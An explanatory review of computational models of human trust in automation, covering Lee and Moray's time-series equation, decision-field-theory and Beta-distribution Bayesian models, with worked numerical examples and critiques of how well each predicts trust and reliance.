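# Computational models of changing trust in automation and how trust is estimated in real time

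## What is being modelled when trust changes over time?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine whose help they can accept or refuse. Automation here includes autopilots, robots, self-driving cars, medical decision aids and AI advisers. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured this attitude for more than three decades, mostly with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Computational models instead describe how trust changes as the machine succeeds and fails. Some predict these changes from the machine's performance record. Others estimate trust from the person's behaviour or bodily signals, and a few pass the estimate back to the machine so it can adjust what it does.

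### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) describes an experiment that separates reliability, reliance and trust, which people often confuse in everyday speech. In the experiment, 130 people each completed 100 trials of a simulated task in which they supervised a swarm of drones with the help of a threat detector. Reliability was the share of trials on which the detector's report was correct, which ranged from 62% to 70%. Reliance was whether the participant followed the report blindly or cross-checked it. Trust was how much the participant reported trusting the detector after each trial.

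A supervisor's trust in a detector, the detector's reliability, and the supervisor's reliance on it can change separately. A miss may lower the supervisor's trust even though the detector is as reliable as it was before. A supervisor with little trust may still accept a report because another task needs attention, and a trusting one may cross-check it because there is time.

The most widely used definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, is that trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust would matter little if a threat detector could never be wrong, or if missing a threat had no consequences. Lee and See borrow from social psychology a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions and finally to behaviour. They place trust at the attitude stage and reliance at the behaviour stage,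 so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that trust and reliance generally rise together but that the strength of the link varies widely, so reliance is sometimes poor evidence of trust.

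Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in a given situation. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") falls short of it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They also describe how closely trust tracks capability. Trust has poor resolution if a large difference in capability between two machines produces only a small difference in trust, and it has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

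Calibration is harder to measure than to define. A trust rating of 65 out of 100 does not mean that the person expects the detector to be right 65% of the time, so ratings cannot be compared directly with the detector's accuracy. Higher trust is also not always better. In the simulations in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. The people were simulated, but this is the pattern overtrust would produce.

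Only part of a person's trust comes from the machine in front of them. A common scheme from the psychologists Hoff and Bashir divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general inclination to trust automation before they encounter a particular system. Situational trust depends on current conditions such as weather, workload or mood, and can shift quickly for reasons unrelated to the machine. Learned trust comes from experience with the system and changes with each success or failure during use. Most of these models are designed to track learned trust. They usually represent disposition as a starting value, or as a difference in how strongly a person reacts. A model whose only input is the machine's performance has to treat situational changes as noise.

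### One reading or many

A questionnaire at the end of a session gives a single trust score. Suppose two supervisors both report trust of 60. One began at 80 and has been losing trust since the detector's first miss, while the other began at 40 and has been gaining trust. A designer would probably want to treat them differently, but Guo and Yang (2020) argue in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that a single reading, which they call a "snapshot" view, cannot tell such people apart.

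Measuring trust repeatedly shows how it changes over time. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments that measured trust several times during an automated drive, around events such as the car handing control back to the driver. Such readings can also be combined into a single figure for the whole session. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) found that the average area under the curve of trust ratings captured the whole experience better than the usual questionnaire given afterwards.

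Asking people to rate their trust interrupts their work. A driver or drone operator cannot stop every few seconds to fill in a scale, especially when the workload is high, which is also when a trust estimate would be most useful. Researchers are therefore interested in models that can estimate trust between ratings, or work without most of them.

### The parts of a trust model

Nearly all the models have the same basic structure. Inputs, usually the machine's performance or its faults, affect a hidden state, trust, which nobody can observe directly. Trust in turn affects things that can be observed, such as ratings, interventions, glances or skin responses. Some models also include actions by the automation, such as explaining itself, asking for help or handing over control.

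A recent example is Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors, and could widen or narrow the formation with a slider. A narrow formation detects survivors better but covers the ground more slowly. With subscripts for the time step, the simplest version of their model is

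trust_(k+1) = A × trust_k + B × performance_k + G × w

intervention_k = C × trust_k + H × w

where w stands for environmental conditions that stay constant during a session. The first line carries trust forward: A sets how much of the old trust survives and B how strongly performance moves it. The second line connects trust to something visible. Williams and colleagues let the coefficients of the first line switch when performance crosses a threshold, so that good and bad performance can have unequal effects.

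This structure can be used for prediction, inference and choosing actions. Prediction estimates a supervisor's current trust from inputs such as a record of hits and misses. Guo and Yang's model works this way and needs no sensors. Inference works backward from observations to find the level of trust that would make, for example, the supervisor's latest cross-check likely. Acting on the estimate also requires a model of how the machine's action will affect trust. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. For example, an accurate forecast of someone's next trust rating is not enough on its own to determine whether an apology from a robot would help.

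The first line above also illustrates the Markov property, the assumption that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for the next step. Two supervisors with equal trust today, the same coefficients and the same new experience must then have equal trust tomorrow, even if one of them suffered a bad failure an hour ago. People may not behave this way, so modellers can give each person different coefficients or enlarge the state. Williams and colleagues also consider a version in which the next value of trust depends on the last two, and the Markov property still holds if the state is defined as that pair of values.

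Inference from observations usually relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each possible state gets a new probability in proportion to its old probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that state were the true one. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let trust be either high or low, and suppose the model gives a 60% chance that it is high. Supervisors with high trust cross-check 20% of reports and those with low trust cross-check 70%. The supervisor now cross-checks:

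P(high | cross-check) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

One cross-check has halved the probability of high trust. It has not settled the matter, since trusting supervisors cross-check too.

Now suppose the detector's report is correct, and that a success turns low trust into high trust 10% of the time and leaves high trust unchanged. The probability of high trust rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37 before the supervisor acts again. If the supervisor then accepts the next report without checking, Bayes' rule gives (0.37 × 0.8) / (0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.3), or about 0.61. Filtering means alternating these two steps, moving the state forward and then correcting it with the new observation. It takes little computation because the Markov property lets the model store only the current probabilities and discard the history.

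### Three regularities

This general form is compatible with almost any pattern of change, so modellers look for regularities that a plausible model should reproduce. Guo and Yang list three. Trust at any moment depends strongly on trust a moment earlier (continuity). Failures usually change trust more than successes do (negativity bias). Trust settles as a person keeps using the same automation (stabilization). The first two go back to Lee and Moray's experiments of the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurization plant, where faults were rare.

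*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how trust changes from one interaction to the next. Seventy-five adults, with a mean age of 23, viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about four famous people to make the memory test harder. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended left or right, and they made a final choice and saw whether it was correct. After every trial, they marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the experimenters converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was right.

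The measure of interest was the change in trust from one trial to the next. It depended on the aid's advice and also on what the person had done before and after it:

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
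| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two further combinations were too rare to analyse. The steps are small for a 100-point scale, which is consistent with continuity, though they may be small partly because participants remembered where they put the last mark. When Yang and colleagues compared cases that differed only in whether the aid was right, falls in trust were about two and a half to three times as large as rises. The differences were 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. The falls varied a good deal between people, with standard deviations about as large as the average fall.

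The table also shows differences that a model would miss if its only input were "success" or "failure". Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the person ended up with the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 when they stuck to their own correct one, although the aid had made the same mistake. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person had first been wrong and by 1.2 when they had first been right. Participants were judging the aid partly by the outcome and partly by comparison with themselves.

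Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when a person gives both equal weight. If someone's trust moves a twentieth of the way toward 100 after each success and a twentieth of the way toward 0 after each failure, then starting from 70, a success adds 1.5 points and a failure removes 3.5, because there is more room below 70 than above it. Much of the asymmetry in the table could arise this way. Guo and Yang provide better evidence of a real bias. They fitted separate weights for successes and failures in a model that already accounts for the room on the scale, and the weight on failures was larger for most of their 39 participants. The size of the bias probably also depends on the setting. In the 2026 simulation work, it varied with how often negative events occurred and whether the robot had a way to repair trust.

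The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of single steps in trust, but it strongly affected final trust. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the 70%, 80% and 90% groups. Yang and colleagues explain this by accumulation, since a less reliable aid produces more of the large downward steps. A rough calculation supports this only in part. If trust rises by 1.5 points each time the aid is right and falls by 4.2 each time it is wrong, it would fall by about 8 points over 40 trials with an aid that is right in 28, and rise by about 37 with one that is right in 36. The predicted gap between the 70% and 90% groups is therefore about 45 points, but the actual gap was 25. Steps of constant size would be expected to overestimate the gap if trust settles over time.

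The evidence that trust stabilizes is thinner than the literature makes it appear. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues found that trust changed and eventually stabilized as operators kept using the same technology. Guo and Yang found the same pattern in most individual trust curves over 100 trials, in which participants steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. But they reanalysed data from the same 2017 experiment, so the two reports are not independent. The detector's reliability also stayed constant throughout each session, so the results don't establish how trust changes when a machine improves with a software update or begins to fail after months of good service.

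Not everyone follows the pattern. Chung and Yang sorted their 130 participants by the shape of their trust curves, and 91 roughly followed the three regularities. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling. A model that assumes the regularities therefore starts with a wrong assumption about three in ten of these participants.

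## How do equations predict trust from a machine's successes and faults?

The simplest way to predict trust is to write it as a weighted sum of past trust and recent events. Lee and Moray published such an equation in 1992, and modellers still compare their own models with it.

### The pasteurization plant

Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

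Lee and Moray's ordinary regressions related trust to two things: whether a fault had just occurred, and how efficiently the plant was running, measured as output divided by input. Those regressions had no memory. They gave the same prediction for an operator who had seen a fault one trial earlier and for one who had never seen any. The time-series equation adds the missing history. In the form that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give, it is

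T(t) = φ1 × T(t−1) + A1 × P(t) + A1 × φ2 × P(t−1) + A2 × F(t) + A2 × φ3 × F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance and F(t) marks a fault. The coefficient φ1 sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. A1 is the weight on performance and A2 is the weight on faults, which should be negative. The coefficients φ2 and φ3 scale those two weights for the previous trial, so an event can still affect trust one trial later. The last term, a(t), is random noise that represents everything else affecting the operator.

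As an invented example, suppose trust has settled at 8, with half of it carrying over to the next trial (φ1 = 0.5) and steady performance supplying the other 4 points. A fault lowers trust by 2 points on the trial when it happens and by 1 more on the next (A2 = −2, φ3 = 0.5). If one fault occurs and performance stays steady, trust runs 8, 6, 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75, so it is still recovering four trials after a fault that lasted one trial.

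Without the term for the previous fault, carry-over alone would determine how fast trust recovers. With φ3 = −0.5, that term would exactly cancel the loss carried over from the previous trial, and trust would return to 8 at once. Analysts can therefore estimate φ3 from the ratings to find out how long a fault keeps lowering trust. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on four experiments with the plant, reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

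Lee's second experiment added self-confidence, meaning operators' confidence in their ability to run the plant by hand. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each of the three automatic controllers. These figures measure how well the model fit operators' reliance, not their trust, and they don't show how well it would forecast what new operators would do. The bias terms may also account for a good part of the fit, since someone who habitually runs the heater by hand is easy to predict from that habit alone. In Lee's third experiment, the model again described the use of automation under different faults, and the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes toward automation, which is some reason to think they are more than a statistical convenience.

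### Trust that follows belief

Operators can only react to a fault they notice. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) therefore models trust as depending on the operator's belief about the machine, which in turn depends on the machine's actual performance. Decision field theory is a psychological theory of choice in which a preference builds up moment by moment until it crosses a threshold and the person decides. Gao and Lee extended it from single decisions to a long series in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

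In their model the operator holds one belief about the automation's capability and another about their own capability at manual control. Trust moves a fixed fraction, s, of the way toward the belief about the automation, B:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise

Self-confidence moves toward the belief about manual control in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator who is using the automation switches to manual control only when this preference falls below a negative threshold, and switches back only when the preference rises above the matching positive threshold.

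Take a fraction of 0.2, trust of 0.9, and a fault that cuts the believed capability to 0.3. Ignoring noise, trust after one step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, then 0.684, then 0.607. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so trust drops quickly at first and then more slowly. To see what this does to reliance, hold self-confidence at 0.6, set the threshold at 0.1, and let believed capability return to 0.9 at step 6:

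| Step | Believed capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 | +0.300 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.780 | +0.180 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.684 | +0.084 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.607 | +0.007 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.546 | −0.054 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.497 | −0.103 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.577 | −0.023 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.642 | +0.042 | Manual |
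| 8 | 0.9 | 0.693 | +0.093 | Manual |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.735 | +0.135 | Automatic |

The operator keeps using the faulty automation for four steps, including one when trust is already below self-confidence, and then avoids the repaired automation for three. The model produces this inertia in reliance because trust lags behind belief and the threshold then delays the switch.

The table assumes that an operator in manual control can see that the automation has recovered. This is realistic for an air traffic controller, who can watch how well the radar is working without acting on what it shows, but a photocopier user can judge the sorting function only by using it. For machines like the photocopier, Gao and Lee let the belief drift slowly back toward its initial value while the automation is off. In their simulations, a drift of one fiftieth of the gap per step worked slightly better than much faster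 or slower ones. At that rate, a belief that had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 would need 55 steps to get back to 0.7, and trust would recover later still. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference in what operators can observe may explain why trust failed to recover fully after a pump improved in Lee and Moray's work, while people in other studies went back to repaired automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence is a simulation, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

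Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a later version of the plant while faults in automatic or manual control grew over successive trials. Some participants heard continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. One hundred simulated operators reproduced 74% to 79% of the variance in how the participants divided their time between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee had chosen several of the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted the same data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new group's behavior.

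Their checks on individual settings are more informative. In the condition where the full model reached 79%, removing the threshold cut the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then kept switching back and forth within a trial, which real operators rarely did. Removing either lag made little difference. The fit was 77% when trust immediately matched the current belief, and 80% when belief immediately matched the machine's true capability. The data therefore support a threshold, but reliance alone gives only weak evidence about how fast trust changes.

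The trust ratings are a more direct test. Correlations between the model's trust and participants' average ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, and the lowest figure was largely due to one person whose confidence collapsed when a fault began. The averages cover only about six people per condition, and a correlation can be high even if the model's trust is always too high or too low by the same amount.

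### Memory, expectation and layers

Gao and Lee's trust equation keeps no record of how a person came to their present level of trust. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, made room for this history by enlarging the state. They studied people's trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. Their starting point was an older model in which trust changes in proportion to the gap between the latest experience and present trust, and to this they added two more pulls:

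change in T = αe × (E − T) + αc × (CT − T) + αb × (BX − T)

E is the latest experience. CT, cumulative trust, is a running average of past trust that gives older values less and less weight. BX, expectation bias, is what the person expects of this particular interaction, and it stays constant throughout. The three α coefficients set how strongly each of these affects trust. After every step, cumulative trust moves a fraction γ of the way toward current trust.

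Suppose two people both have trust of 0.5 when the sensor fails, which counts as an experience of 0. Let αe be 0.2 and the other two coefficients 0.1. The first person has cumulative trust of 0.8 and an expectation of 0.9. The failure lowers their trust by 0.10, but cumulative trust raises it by 0.03 and expectation by 0.04, for a net loss of 0.03. The second person has cumulative trust of 0.4 and an expectation of 0.3, so the same failure lowers their trust by 0.13, more than four times as much.

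*Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) reports that these two additions made the model more accurate, and that Akash and colleagues grouped participants by nationality (United States or India) and gender. In *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions* (2019), Reid, Hu and colleagues extended this work with two experiments, one on 581 people and one on 333. The second experiment separated misses from false alarms. US participants had lower trust than Indian participants and reacted more strongly to misses.

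Numbers of that size help in comparing groups but are less useful to a machine with one user. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, point out that the 2019 model obtains a continuous quantity from people's either-or responses by averaging over the participants. Averaging can hide how individuals change. If 100 people each switch from relying on a sensor to ignoring it, all at different moments, the share who rely on it falls smoothly even though nobody changed gradually. A smooth equation could fit that decline very well and misdescribe every person. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that the 2017 model needs people to report whether they trust the machine, so it cannot predict trust from their behaviour in real time.

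Expectation bias and cumulative trust roughly correspond to the dispositional and learned layers in Hoff and Bashir's scheme. *Measuring Human’s Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (Alzahrani, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, models initial, situational and learned trust as separate layers. The case for a situational layer rests partly on Alzahrani's studies in Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, where the importance of controllability, ease of use and perceived risk varied with culture and setting. Alzahrani then tested and refined the model while people played games with a robot over repeated sessions. Participants' own trust scores significantly predicted the model's scores, as did session number. This is evidence that the model follows trust in the right direction, but its errors for any one person could still be large, so the results don't establish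 whether a robot could safely act on the estimate.

### Why modellers keep using linear equations

Linear equations are still popular more than thirty years after the pasteurization experiments, mainly because a researcher can fit them to very little data and then read the result. Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 model is a good example. It describes a driver's trust in an automated car as

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

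where d is 1 when the car is passing a construction zone and 0 otherwise, and each step lasts a second. Perceived risk and mental workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, risk is below one, or workload is above one. This makes 12 numbers per driver, which the researchers could estimate from about eight minutes of driving. Probabilistic rivals, including one that gives trust and self-confidence a few discrete levels so that a machine can plan around them, have many more quantities to estimate.

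Among the drivers the model fitted well, a was close to 1 for trust, so trust changed slowly. If a were 0.98, for instance, a disturbance to trust would lose half its effect in about 34 seconds. For the same drivers, b was negative on average, so construction zones lowered trust. The car never made a mistake in this experiment, so a model driven only by successes and faults would have missed these changes in trust, which followed the difficulty of the road alone.

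The model fit many of the 16 drivers well and some poorly. For nine drivers, the typical error (RMSE) was within 10 points on a 100-point scale for all three states. The model matched reliance more than 80% of the time for 13 drivers, but three of those are weaker evidence because the fitted model predicted that the driver would never switch.

Jeevanandam and Jain then took seven drivers whose data the model had fitted well, estimated the model from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy for reliance stayed above 80% for four of them. For the other three it was 67%, 41% and 36%, and the last two are worse than tossing a coin. For the driver at 41%, accuracy had been 91% when the model was fitted to the whole drive. This driver's workload ratings had not changed at all in the first half, so the model could not be used to estimate how workload would respond later.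 Being able to fit a model to eight minutes of data is therefore an advantage only if the measurements vary during that time.

A forecast like this is also a single number with no estimate of its error. Lee and Moray's equation and Gao and Lee's both contain a noise term, but Gao and Lee used theirs to vary the simulated operators, not to express uncertainty about a real one. Akash and colleagues' equations, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present them, have no noise term.

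*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) keeps the linear equation but adds an error that can take any value within fixed limits, so the estimate becomes a range. Suppose trust lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a is 0.9, c is 0.05, the road is clear and the error is at most 0.02 either way. One second later, trust must lie between 0.39 and 0.61. If the driver then does something possible only when trust exceeds 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.61.

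In their new experiment with 20 drivers, they could analyse only 15, because three had not changed their reliance early in the drive and two had crashed. The estimated range was compatible with the driver's own ratings at least 75% of the time for 11 drivers, but only half the time for two. The width of the range matters as much as the hit rate, because a very wide range is easily compatible with the ratings. Four drivers had perfect scores, but the estimates covered less than half a percent of the possible states for one of them and 38% for another. The method predicted reliance up to a minute ahead better than the same equation run forward without corrections, and better than a particle filter, a standard technique that tracks a hidden state with many weighted guesses.

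Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray neither justify using a straight-line rule, which adds up trust, performance and faults, nor test it against an alternative. One possible defence is that almost any smooth relationship looks straight over a short enough range, and trust usually changes in small steps. This defence is weakest for serious failures, when prediction matters most.

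In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault lowers trust by the same number of points whether trust is high or low. With the carry-over and fault weight from the earlier example, a fault would lower an operator's trust from a settled level of 2 to 0, on a scale that starts at 1. Equations that move trust toward a target avoid this because trust cannot overshoot the target. However, they use the same fraction for rises and falls, so their only negativity bias comes from trust having more room to fall than to rise. Williams and colleagues address this by using different coefficients when performance is poor. An equation that only adds effects together also cannot represent the finding that wrong advice lowers trust more when the person ends up with the wrong answer, unless the modeller adds a term for that combination. In a comparison on data from the 2017 drone experiment, Guo and Yang's model, which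 counts successes and failures separately, predicted trust more accurately than Lee and Moray's equation.

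## How does a Bayesian model turn successes and failures into a trust estimate?

Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals, one for the machine's successes and one for its failures, and predicts trust by dividing the success total by the sum of the two. The totals are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. The longer someone has used the machine, the less a single event changes the predicted trust. Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, subtracts the same number of points for every fault, however long the operator has been using the plant.

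### Counting with a Beta distribution

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed using this distribution to rate traders on sites such as eBay. The unknown quantity is x, the chance that a trader's next deal will be a good one. The distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and gives each possible value of x a density proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

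A Beta(α, β) distribution describes the probability x that a deal with a trader is good. When α and β are both 1, every value of x is equally plausible, which suits a trader nobody has dealt with. Under Bayes' rule, each good deal multiplies the density by x, which raises α by 1, and each bad deal multiplies it by 1 − x, which raises β by 1. After seven good deals and one bad one, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), and its mean, α / (α + β), is 0.8.

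The sum of the parameters reflects how much evidence supports the mean. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

### The update rule

Guo and Yang made two changes when they applied this to trust in a robot. Their distribution describes the trust rating a person will give, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the robot's chance of success. They also let successes and failures count for more or less than 1, with weights that differ from person to person:

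after a success: α increases by w_s, and β stays the same

after a failure: β increases by w_f, and α stays the same

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The starting values, α0 and β0, stand for the person's good and bad experiences with automation in general. (The preprint of Guo and Yang's paper swaps success and failure in the sentence after this equation, but the equation itself is correct.)

In an invented example, a supervisor has α = 10, β = 5, w_s = 2 and w_f = 5. Predicted trust starts at 10/15, or 0.667. If the detector's next report is right, trust rises to 12/17, or 0.706. If it is wrong, trust falls to 10/20, or 0.500. It would then take five correct reports in a row to bring trust back to 0.667.

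If the same supervisor sees 80 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, the parameters grow to 170 and 105, and trust is 0.618. One more failure lowers trust to 0.607, a drop of about 1 point out of 100, whereas the same failure lowered it by 17 points at the start. The model thus reproduces stabilization, and it also reproduces continuity because each update starts from the previous totals.

Negativity bias depends on the weights and on the current level of trust. Failures have the larger effect whenever α / β exceeds

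(w_s × D + w_s × w_f) / (w_f × D + w_s × w_f)

where D is α + β. For the supervisor at the start, this threshold is 40/85, which corresponds to trust of 0.32. Below that level a success would move trust more than a failure, even though failures carry two and a half times the weight, because there is so little trust left to lose.

The state in this model is a pair of numbers, so two people with equal trust can react differently to the same event. A supervisor with α = 100 and β = 50 also has trust of 0.667, but with the same weights a failure lowers it only to 0.645. The prediction depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order, so ten failures lead to the same final trust whether they come at the start or the end of a session. This strong assumption conflicts with the pasteurization data, in which a fault had its largest effect soon after it happened.

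### Long-run trust is not reliability

If the machine's reliability r stays constant, the starting values eventually cease to matter and trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With 80% reliability and the weights above, this is 1.6 / 2.6, or 0.615. Trust settles at the machine's actual reliability only if the two weights are equal:

| Weights | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
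|---|---|---|---|
| w_s = 2, w_f = 5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| w_s = w_f | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| w_s = 5, w_f = 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In the model, an estimate of 0.62 is where this supervisor's ratings settle after long experience with a detector that is 80% reliable. The difference between the two numbers is therefore not evidence that the supervisor trusts the detector too little and needs encouragement.

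The formula fits the picture-memory experiment described earlier fairly well. Yang and colleagues found average final trust of 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability. If a success counts 0.6 times as much as a failure, the formula predicts long-run values of 58, 71 and 84. The predicted gap between the least and most reliable aids is 26 points, close to the actual 25, whereas steps of constant size would give a gap of 45. This is only a rough check, since the ratio of 0.6 was chosen to fit the three averages and 40 trials may not be long enough for trust to settle.

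The same experiment suggests that starting values can matter for some time, because people's general propensity to trust still significantly predicted their trust after the fortieth trial, alongside the aid's reliability. In the model, starting values have this lasting effect if α0 and β0 are large compared with the weights. With a starting sum of only 15, as in the worked example, an initial difference of 33 points between two people would shrink to about 4 after 40 trials with an 80% reliable machine.

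### Fitting the model to one person

A machine has to estimate four numbers for each new user: α0, β0, w_s and w_f. Guo and Yang estimate them by combining the user's first few ratings with data from previous users of the same machine.

For each earlier user, Guo and Yang find the four parameter values that make that person's trust ratings most probable given the machine's record. The distribution of these values across users becomes the prior, which shows how common each value is. Guo and Yang treat the four parameters as independent of one another because, they acknowledge, the dataset was small. A new user then rates their trust after every trial of a short training session. The model's parameters for this user are the values that maximize the probability of those ratings multiplied by the prior probability of the values.

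In an invented example, a user starts with α = 10 and β = 5, sees a failure, and reports trust of 0.6. If w_f is 5, the distribution after the failure is Beta(10, 10), whose density at 0.6 is 2.44. If w_f is 1, it is Beta(10, 6), with a density of 3.10. The rating therefore favours the lower weight by a factor of 1.27. But if the higher weight was twice as common among earlier users, its density is doubled to 4.88, which exceeds 3.10, so the model keeps the higher weight. Three ratings that each favoured the lower weight by the same factor would be just enough to make the model switch, because 1.27³ is about 2.05.

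After training, the user rates their trust only occasionally. Between ratings, the parameters stay fixed and predicted trust changes only with the machine's successes and failures. The model refits its parameters after each new rating, so predicted trust can jump at that point.

### The drone test

Guo and Yang tested the model on the 39 people in the 2017 drone experiment who had received binary alerts from the threat detector. Participants could not view the display for steering the four drones and the drones' images at the same time, so on each trial they had to decide whether to check the detector's report. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

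The researchers treated each participant in turn as the new user and built the prior from the other 38. The model received the participant's ratings for the first 10 trials and then one rating in every 10. They ran two older models on the same data, Lee and Moray's equation and OPTIMo, a dynamic Bayesian network that normally also uses the person's behaviour:

| Model | Mean RMSE (trust from 0 to 1) | Standard deviation across participants |
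|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Lee and Moray | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.080 |

A typical error of 7 points out of 100 is good for a model that uses no sensors, and both differences were statistically significant. The comparison with Lee and Moray's equation is more informative than the one with OPTIMo. To give all three models the same inputs, Guo and Yang restricted them to the machine's performance history, which removed the behavioural evidence OPTIMo was designed to use. OPTIMo's score is therefore weak evidence of how well the full model works.

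Guo and Yang did not report results for a simpler method, which is to repeat a person's last rating until the next one arrives. This method might have done quite well, because most participants' trust had settled well before the end of the session. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the Beta model and how much from the 18 ratings each participant had supplied by the end.

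The results suggest that frequent ratings reduce the error more than longer training does. With 10 training trials, the error was 0.059 when participants gave a rating every 2 trials, 0.064 for every 5, 0.072 for every 10 and 0.085 for every 25. Going from 5 training trials to 40, with a rating every 10 trials afterwards, reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. A few questions spread over the session are therefore probably more useful to a designer than a long series at the start.

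### Three types of user

The prediction error varied widely between people. Guo and Yang used a clustering algorithm to group the 39 participants by their prediction error and the average logarithm of their trust, which distinguishes people whose ratings stay near zero. They found the disbelievers and oscillators described earlier, and a third type, "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings followed the model closely.

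These labels go beyond what the method can show. Someone is classed as a Bayesian decision maker if a curve with four adjustable numbers fits their ratings well. A good fit doesn't show that they reason by Bayes' rule, which doesn't include counting a failure two and a half times as heavily as a success. Oscillators are largely defined by the model's failure to predict their ratings, so the group could include people who reacted to something the model left out as well as people who moved the slider carelessly.

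The same types appeared in later studies, including Chung and Yang's experiment with a less reliable detector. Their average fitted values show what the model does with each type:

| Type | α0 | β0 | w_s | w_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbeliever | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillator | 3.83 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

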